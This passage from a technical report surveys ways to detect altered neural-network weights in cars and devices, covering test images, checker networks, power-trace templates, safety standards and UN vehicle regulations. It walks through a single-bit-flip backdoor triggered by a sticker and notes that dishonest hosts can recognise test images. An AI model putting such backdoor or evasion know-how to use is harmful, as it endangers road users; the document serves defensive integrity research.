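At these average rates, detecting the bit flips with 99% probability would take eight SDBF images, 16 PublicCheck images or about 15,000 sensitive samples. More would be needed in practice, because some altered networks react much less than the average. Sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images here, so the 99.95% from 2019 applies to the alterations in that experiment, not to small changes in general. Hoque and colleagues deliberately made the newer test hard by choosing flips that changed as few predictions as possible,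 as an attacker who wants to install a backdoor would.

They also found that a dishonest host can often recognise test images and answer them correctly. If the host knows which method produced them, all five methods need more than ten times as many images as a test with ordinary images. Test images kept an advantage only in a few cases where the host did not know the method and recognised them poorly.

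Language models often give different answers to the same question, so *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead of looking for an exact match. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which also vary slightly between runs. The method detected a single step of further training, but one step usually changes many weights, so the result may not carry over to a single bit flip.

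### The time a test image takes

Every test image requires a complete inference. In the earlier example of a car with a 50 ms camera interval, inference takes 35 ms, and the remaining 15 ms is too short to process a test image. Unless the hardware can process two images together, each test replaces a camera image. In the openpilot example, running eight tests within the 1.2 s available for detection would replace a third of the camera images.

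In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) try to save time by running stored images only when the network's prediction seems uncertain. Their method first checks whether the sum of a layer's outputs is unusually large. If the sum looks normal but the network's two highest scores are close together, the system runs the stored images and raises an alarm if any answer is wrong.

The team tested this on a small 32-bit classifier with random permanent faults in its weights. Checking the sums alone caught 98.5% of the wrong answers, but only 17% of the dangerous faults, meaning those that could cause a wrong answer. Flips in the top exponent bit are easy to catch and ruin many answers, so they account for most of the 98.5%. With 21 stored images, the method caught 99.67% of wrong answers and 92.5% of dangerous faults. With five images, it still caught 86.8% of dangerous faults.

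The stored images ran after about 5.5% of normal inferences. On average, this adds 5.5% more work per stored image, or 28% for five images and 116% for 21. The delays would also come in bursts, since running 21 images at 35 ms each takes 735 ms. A car with 20 camera images per second would have to run all 21 about once a second. Spreading the test images evenly over time would suit a vehicle better.

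### A small network that checks a large one

In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use a second network instead of stored answers. They train this much smaller checker to imitate the main network, and both networks classify every image. If the networks agree, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the main network classifies the image again, and the system accepts its second answer whether or not it matches the checker's.

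The extra computation is

overhead = c + d

where c is the checker's computation as a share of the main network's, and d is the share of images on which they disagree. A larger checker raises c but usually lowers d. In the paper's example, a checker that needs 1% of the computation but is wrong on 20% of images costs 21% in total, while one that needs 5% and is wrong on 8% costs 13%.

The team flipped bits in 8-bit networks, choosing the bits either at random or with the search by Rakin and colleagues. Coverage is the share of the resulting wrong answers that the checker detected.

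| Images | Classes | Extra computation | Coverage, random flips | Coverage, chosen flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Everyday objects (Tiny-ImageNet) | 200 | 36.8% | 83.0% | 99.98% |

The paper's summary reports a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation, but the amount of extra computation depends on how well a small network can do the same task, and traffic signs are relatively easy. On those images, a check for unusually large values inside the network caught only 3% of the wrong answers caused by random flips. A similar check worked much better in *DOC*, where flips in 32-bit weights could produce enormous values.

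Some answers would miss their deadline, which the average overhead does not show. Even without a fault, the traffic-sign networks disagreed on 1.25% of images, which would be once every four seconds at 20 images per second. Each disagreement adds a second 35 ms inference, so the answer arrives after the 50 ms deadline. Li and colleagues mention that designers of real-time systems need to consider this delay.

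DeepDyve also assumes that a fault won't occur twice in a row. This is reasonable for a particle strike during a calculation, but an altered weight stays in memory. The main network would give the same wrong answer on the second inference, and the system would accept it. A car maker could fix this by starting a full weight check whenever the checker still disagrees after the second inference, or when disagreements become unusually frequent.

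### Comparing power use with a template

A processor's power use depends partly on the numbers it is processing. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) use this to test a network without reading its weights or outputs. They ran four small networks on an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with one Arm Cortex-M4 core, and measured the voltage across a resistor in its power supply 96 million times per second.

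Before deployment, they recorded the device's power use during 500 inferences on the same input. They filtered the recordings to keep only frequencies near 225 kHz, where this device's power use varied with the computation. They then used one recording as a template and correlated the other 499 with it to measure how much the power use of an unaltered network normally varies.

To test the network later, the verifier records five more inferences on the same input and calculates each one's correlation with the template. It then applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the new and old correlations together and gives the probability of such a ranking if nothing has changed. For example, if all five new values were lower than all 499 old ones, the probability would be one in 266 billion. The verifier raises an alarm when the probability is below one in 100,000.

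With five recordings, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered networks and raised no false alarms in 400 trials with unaltered ones. The alterations included backdoors, retraining on wrong labels, and changes to four weights in the last layer. In a separate test on the smallest network, it also detected all 100 single-bit changes to an early layer.

But with three recordings, it found only 9% to 27% of the four-weight changes, depending on the network, and raised false alarms in 26% to 77% of trials without any change. The false alarms are hard to explain, because a threshold of one in 100,000 should make them very rare with any number of recordings. Gradual temperature changes could be one cause, since the test assumes that the recordings are independent. Until someone explains this result, the calculated probabilities are not a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Even 400 trials without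 a false alarm only show that the rate is probably below 0.75%. If the verifier ran once a minute, that could still mean a false alarm about every two hours.

Michscan probably can't scale to a driving computer in its present form. Paul and Zuzak assume that the device runs only one application, but a driving computer runs many programs on several processors, all of which affect its power use. Every device also needs its own template, and a new one after every model update. The test can't distinguish tampering from a failing component or a change in the environment. Michscan seems better suited to a small sensor with its own microcontroller, where reading the weights may be impossible.

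### A backdoor and a broken multiplier

A backdoor can pass a behavioural test. Suppose a network classifies traffic signs and gives every stop sign a score of 5 for "stop" and 2 + w·t for "speed limit", where w is an 8-bit weight and t is the output of a neuron that reacts only to a certain yellow sticker. An attacker flips one bit of w, changing it from 1 to 65.

| Image | t | "Speed limit" score, w = 1 | "Speed limit" score, w = 65 |
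|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop sign | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.5 |

Without the sticker, the altered network produces exactly the same scores as before, so no number of ordinary test images will reveal the change. With the sticker, "speed limit" scores higher than "stop". A weight comparison can detect the change without the sticker, because the byte in memory is 65 and the reference value was computed from 1.

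A sensitive sample could reveal the change if it activated the neuron slightly. At t = 0.01, the score would be 2.65 instead of 2.01. A test would detect this only if it compared scores, because the predicted class would still be "stop". The backdoors in the experiments by Hoque and colleagues were easier to detect than this one because retraining had changed many weights. None of these experiments tested a backdoor made with a single bit flip.

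If one of the chip's multipliers is broken so that the bit worth 64 in its result is always 1, it calculates 3 × 4 as 76 instead of 12. Every weight still matches its reference value, but a stored test image will probably produce wrong scores because the chip uses the same multiplier to calculate them. A test image would also have revealed the altered cuBLAS instruction in *GPUBreach*.

The table applies the same reasoning to all four methods. The entries for the second network assume that an attacker has not altered it too.

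| What goes wrong | Weight comparison | Stored test images | Second network | Power template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weight with no effect yet | Yes, once the verifier reads it | Only if an image makes it matter | No | Yes, on a microcontroller |
| Backdoor with its trigger in view | Yes, once the verifier reads it | Only if an image makes it matter | Probably, but repeating the inference repeats the error | Yes, on a microcontroller |
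| Lasting fault in the arithmetic | No | Yes, if it changes an output | Often, but repeating the inference may repeat the error | Possibly, but untested |
| Fault during a single inference | No | No, unless a test is running | Usually, and repeating the inference corrects it | No, unless a test is running |

Test images are a poor substitute for checking the weights directly when the verifier can read them. A desktop core can check all of Apollo's weights with xxHash in about 11 ms, less than a third of the 35 ms that one test image takes in the example above. Test images are more useful as an additional check, because they also test the arithmetic and the program code. Running one per second would replace 5% of the camera images, and a wrong answer could trigger an immediate check of all the weights. If the weights pass, the fault is probably in the computation, and the car should switch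 to a fallback on other hardware.

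## What safety standards require and what products check

Engineers checked the memory of running machines piece by piece long before cars used neural networks. A factory controller may run for months without a restart, so testing memory only at start-up would miss later faults. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, has described periodic memory tests since at least 2000, and ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles. These tests are a form of asynchronous checking, but they usually go through the memory in order instead of sampling it at random.

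### Memory tests on a microcontroller

Microchip's *Flash and EEPROM*, a guide for its AVR microcontrollers, recommends storing several checksums so that a program can check one section of memory at a time. This is a block-by-block sweep of program code and settings instead of weights.

STMicroelectronics' *STM32C5 series safety manual* describes a similar test for another family of microcontrollers. The program computes a digest of the flash memory at regular intervals and compares it with a stored value. Safety engineers call this digest a signature, although it doesn't involve a private key. The manual warns that the test takes a long time and recommends using the chip's built-in CRC circuit.

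The manual has separate tests for working memory. One writes patterns of zeros and ones into the cells and reads them back to find cells that no longer work. The program has to save the contents first and restore them afterwards, so if a stray particle has already flipped a bit in a working cell, the test will restore the wrong value. STMicroelectronics therefore also requires a periodic checksum of any program code that runs from working memory, and a checksum for arrays of safety-related data. The weights of a small neural network running on this chip would be such an array.

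The chip's memory also has ECC, but ECC checks data only when the processor reads it. Errors can accumulate in areas of memory that the processor rarely reads, so the manual recommends checking those areas periodically. A car's fallback model might not run for months, which is another reason to check its integrity separately.

The manual also recommends testing the ECC circuit by planting errors in memory and confirming that the circuit reports them. Engineers could similarly test a weight verifier by including a dummy block designed not to match its reference value and confirming that the verifier reports it.

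### What diagnostic coverage measures

Safety standards rate a test by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that it detects. If faults of type i occur at rate λᵢ and the test detects a fraction dᵢ of them, then

coverage = Σ λᵢdᵢ / Σ λᵢ

IEC 61508 rates diagnostic coverage as low, medium or high, and STMicroelectronics puts medium at 90% and high at 99%. In a university lecture, Walsch (2015) rates a simple checksum as low; it misses an even number of errors in the same column of bits. The Technical University of Munich's *FMEA handout* rates an 8-bit CRC as medium. The rating also depends on how much data each digest covers, so engineers need to consider block size when choosing digest length.

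Independent assessors check such claims. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, confirmed 90% coverage for the processor and working-memory tests in an STMicroelectronics test library and 99% for its flash tests. Its certificate applies only if the company using the library follows the safety manual.

Coverage is an average weighted by how often each fault occurs, so it can't predict whether a test will detect an attack. Suppose a verifier checks all of Apollo's blocks except a fixed 1%. If random faults are equally likely in every block, its coverage is 99%, but an attacker who alters only skipped blocks will never be detected.

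Functional safety standards deal with systematic faults, such as design mistakes, and random faults, according to the memory manufacturer Micron. They are not designed to cover attacks. The hardware part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011), for example, requires manufacturers to evaluate whether random hardware failures could violate a safety goal. A manufacturer can therefore have good evidence of a memory test's fault coverage without knowing anything about how the test would perform against an attacker.

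### Whether a random sample counts

According to the STMicroelectronics manual, a test in a continuously operating system counts towards coverage only if it runs at least once per process safety time, IEC 61508's counterpart to the fault-tolerant time interval. Under the 1.3 s limit from the openpilot simulations, the 0.4 s sweep of openpilot's blocks would qualify, but the 5 s sweep of Apollo's blocks would not.

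Random sampling doesn't fit this rule well, because no number of rounds is certain to include every block. An engineer could argue that the probability of detection within the limit should count instead. For a lasting fault in one block of openpilot, that probability was 96%, which is above the 90% required for medium coverage but below the 99% required for high. Reaching 99% would require reading 991 blocks (about 4 MB) per round instead of 726. An assessor might accept this argument, since random faults do not depend on the verifier's choices, but it is an interpretation of the rule. A sweep that finishes within the limit meets the rule without this argument.

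### The specification for AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements, and gives the trained model as an example of such an element. A memory fault that changes a weight is therefore within its scope. This does not imply that a manufacturer must compare the weights with a reference value during operation, because ECC, a second network or a check at each inference could also address the fault.

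The document is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It covers general principles of machine learning and does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

According to Martín and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, proposes running several different networks and taking a vote on their outputs. If a fault changes one network's answer, the others can outvote it. Like DeepDyve's second network, though, voting can't detect an altered weight until it affects an answer.

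### The UN rules on attacks and updates

Separate rules cover attacks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity conditions for approving a type of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against those it identifies, and take measures to detect and respond to attacks. The approval authority examines the documents and tests a vehicle, and it must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this work.

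The regulation also requires "continual" monitoring, but this duty applies to the manufacturer's processes, not to checking software while a car drives. These processes must cover vehicles already on the road and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by analysing logs at a central office, without any program in the car that reads the weights.

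A duty to check weights could still follow from the risk assessment. If the manufacturer concludes that an attacker could alter the weights and cause a crash, it must take proportionate measures, which could include a runtime integrity check or preventing other programs from writing to the memory. The regulation lists threats, but manufacturers must also consider other relevant ones. In 2022, a UN working party noted a workshop's conclusion that the list should not become a checklist (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2022).

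Whether a manufacturer includes a weight check depends heavily on how it rates the risk. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* gives a low risk rating to the manipulation of a car's data or code through its communication channels, a rating it uses for attacks that are difficult or would have little effect. A manufacturer that agreed might decide against a weight check. But UNECE requires a process for keeping the risk assessment current, and the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs in 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to reconsider such a rating for computers with similar memory.

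UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to document that their software update process is secure and that nobody can change the software identification numbers without authorisation. Intecs Solutions (2021), summarising the rules, adds that manufacturers must ensure the integrity and authenticity of updates. Like load-time signing, these duties don't cover later changes in memory, and an identification number shows only which version the car should be running.

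The regulation uses the term "integrity validation data" for checksums and hashes. A manufacturer could sign digests of a model's blocks together with each update and check the model against them while the car drives. This would sensibly extend the update rules, but the duty to deliver updates securely does not by itself require it.

| Document | What it states | What follows only by interpretation |
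|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, hardware part | Manufacturers must evaluate random hardware failures | A periodic digest of the weights is a suitable test |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Its scope includes random hardware errors in trained models | The car should check its weights during operation |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers must assess risks, protect the vehicle, and detect and respond to attacks | Altered weights are a risk that justifies a runtime check |
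| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturers must protect updates and software identification numbers | The digests delivered with an update should also serve as reference values |

The two UN regulations already affect most new cars in Europe. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, the EU's cybersecurity rules have also applied to existing types of mass-produced car since July 2024. The agency describes both regulations as audit-based, with interviews and a review of the manufacturer's management systems. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain cybersecurity approval, so a car maker that buys its neural network from another company still has to manage the risks that come with it.

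### Sixteen bytes in an iPhone model

The best public evidence of what a large manufacturer does comes from phones. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems. They then altered two models on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, which they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions on changing the system.

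Agyemang and colleagues altered the weights of two models. The first decides whether to group events or show the most recent ones, and its weight file is 208 bytes long. Overwriting four weights, or 16 bytes, changed its answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. The second model predicts whether someone will use a widget, and reversing the signs of weights in 64 bytes changed every answer tested. The system loaded both altered models without reporting an error, and the team found no checksum, signature or other check of the weights in the code they inspected.

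Apple keeps these models on a sealed part of the disk, and according to the paper the phone verifies the seal when it starts. An attacker with administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone can read the models but can't change them. The team needed the jailbreak to make the disk writable, and restarting the phone restored the original behaviour. They suggest that an attacker who controls the start-up process could make the changes permanent.

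No second check caught the change once the team had disabled the seal. Because the seal was off, the experiment can't show what the seal would detect on an ordinary phone. The team tested the models directly and did not observe an altered answer reaching an app or a system service. They did not report the missing weight check to Apple because exploiting it requires extensive access.

Computing time probably doesn't explain why the check is missing. The weight files in the collection, which spans several devices, total about 800 MB, and a desktop core could compute BLAKE2 digests for all of them in about 0.7 s. Agyemang and colleagues recommend checking a digest of each file at loading. This would have caught every harmful change they made, but it wouldn't catch a later change in memory.

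Three of the models, in eleven copies across Apple's systems, have a setting that lets the device retrain them for its user. A fixed reference value would cause a false alarm after every legitimate retraining. A car that adapted a network to its driver would have the same problem. To avoid false alarms, the training program would need permission to replace the reference values, but an attacker who took over that program could then approve any weights.

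### Research on protecting models in devices

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on phones and other small devices. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with threats to intellectual property, such as copying a model, but half of the defences addressed that problem. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with misleading inputs, which no defence paper in the review addressed.

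This imbalance matters for integrity because a defence against copying may not detect changes, as with the encryption in *TESSERA*. The review also cites a survey of very small devices in which secure start-up and write protection were practical, but the more demanding defences needed too much computing power.

Neither the review nor the Apple audit shows what car makers do. Apple has much less reason than a car maker to check its weights during operation, because a wrong widget suggestion can't injure anyone. But the results suggest that a car maker shouldn't assume software written for consumer devices includes such a check.

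### What outsiders can find out

Some chip makers publish detailed safety manuals that describe what a product's designer should do, but these don't show whether the designer did it. STMicroelectronics makes the customer responsible for the periodic flash test. Two products with the same chip can therefore differ in how often they check their memory, or in whether they check it at all. Two cars with the same driving computer could differ in the same way if the computer's maker left checking the neural network's weights to the car maker.

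The public can't tell from a car's approval whether it checks its neural network's weights, or how well, because the approval mark looks the same either way. UN Regulation 155 requires the approval authority to keep a manufacturer's proprietary information confidential. The approval documents must remain available to the authority for at least ten years after production ends, but they don't have to be available to buyers or independent researchers.

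Researchers could test a car they own, as Agyemang and colleagues tested a virtual phone. With the car stationary, they could change one weight in memory, leave it changed for several minutes and watch for an alarm. An alarm would show that the car can detect the change. The absence of an alarm would be harder to interpret, because the car might check its weights only while driving, or record the mismatch without informing the driver. To measure detection probability and detection time, they would have to repeat the test many times, changing weights in different blocks, and they would probably need the manufacturer's help to find the weights in memory.
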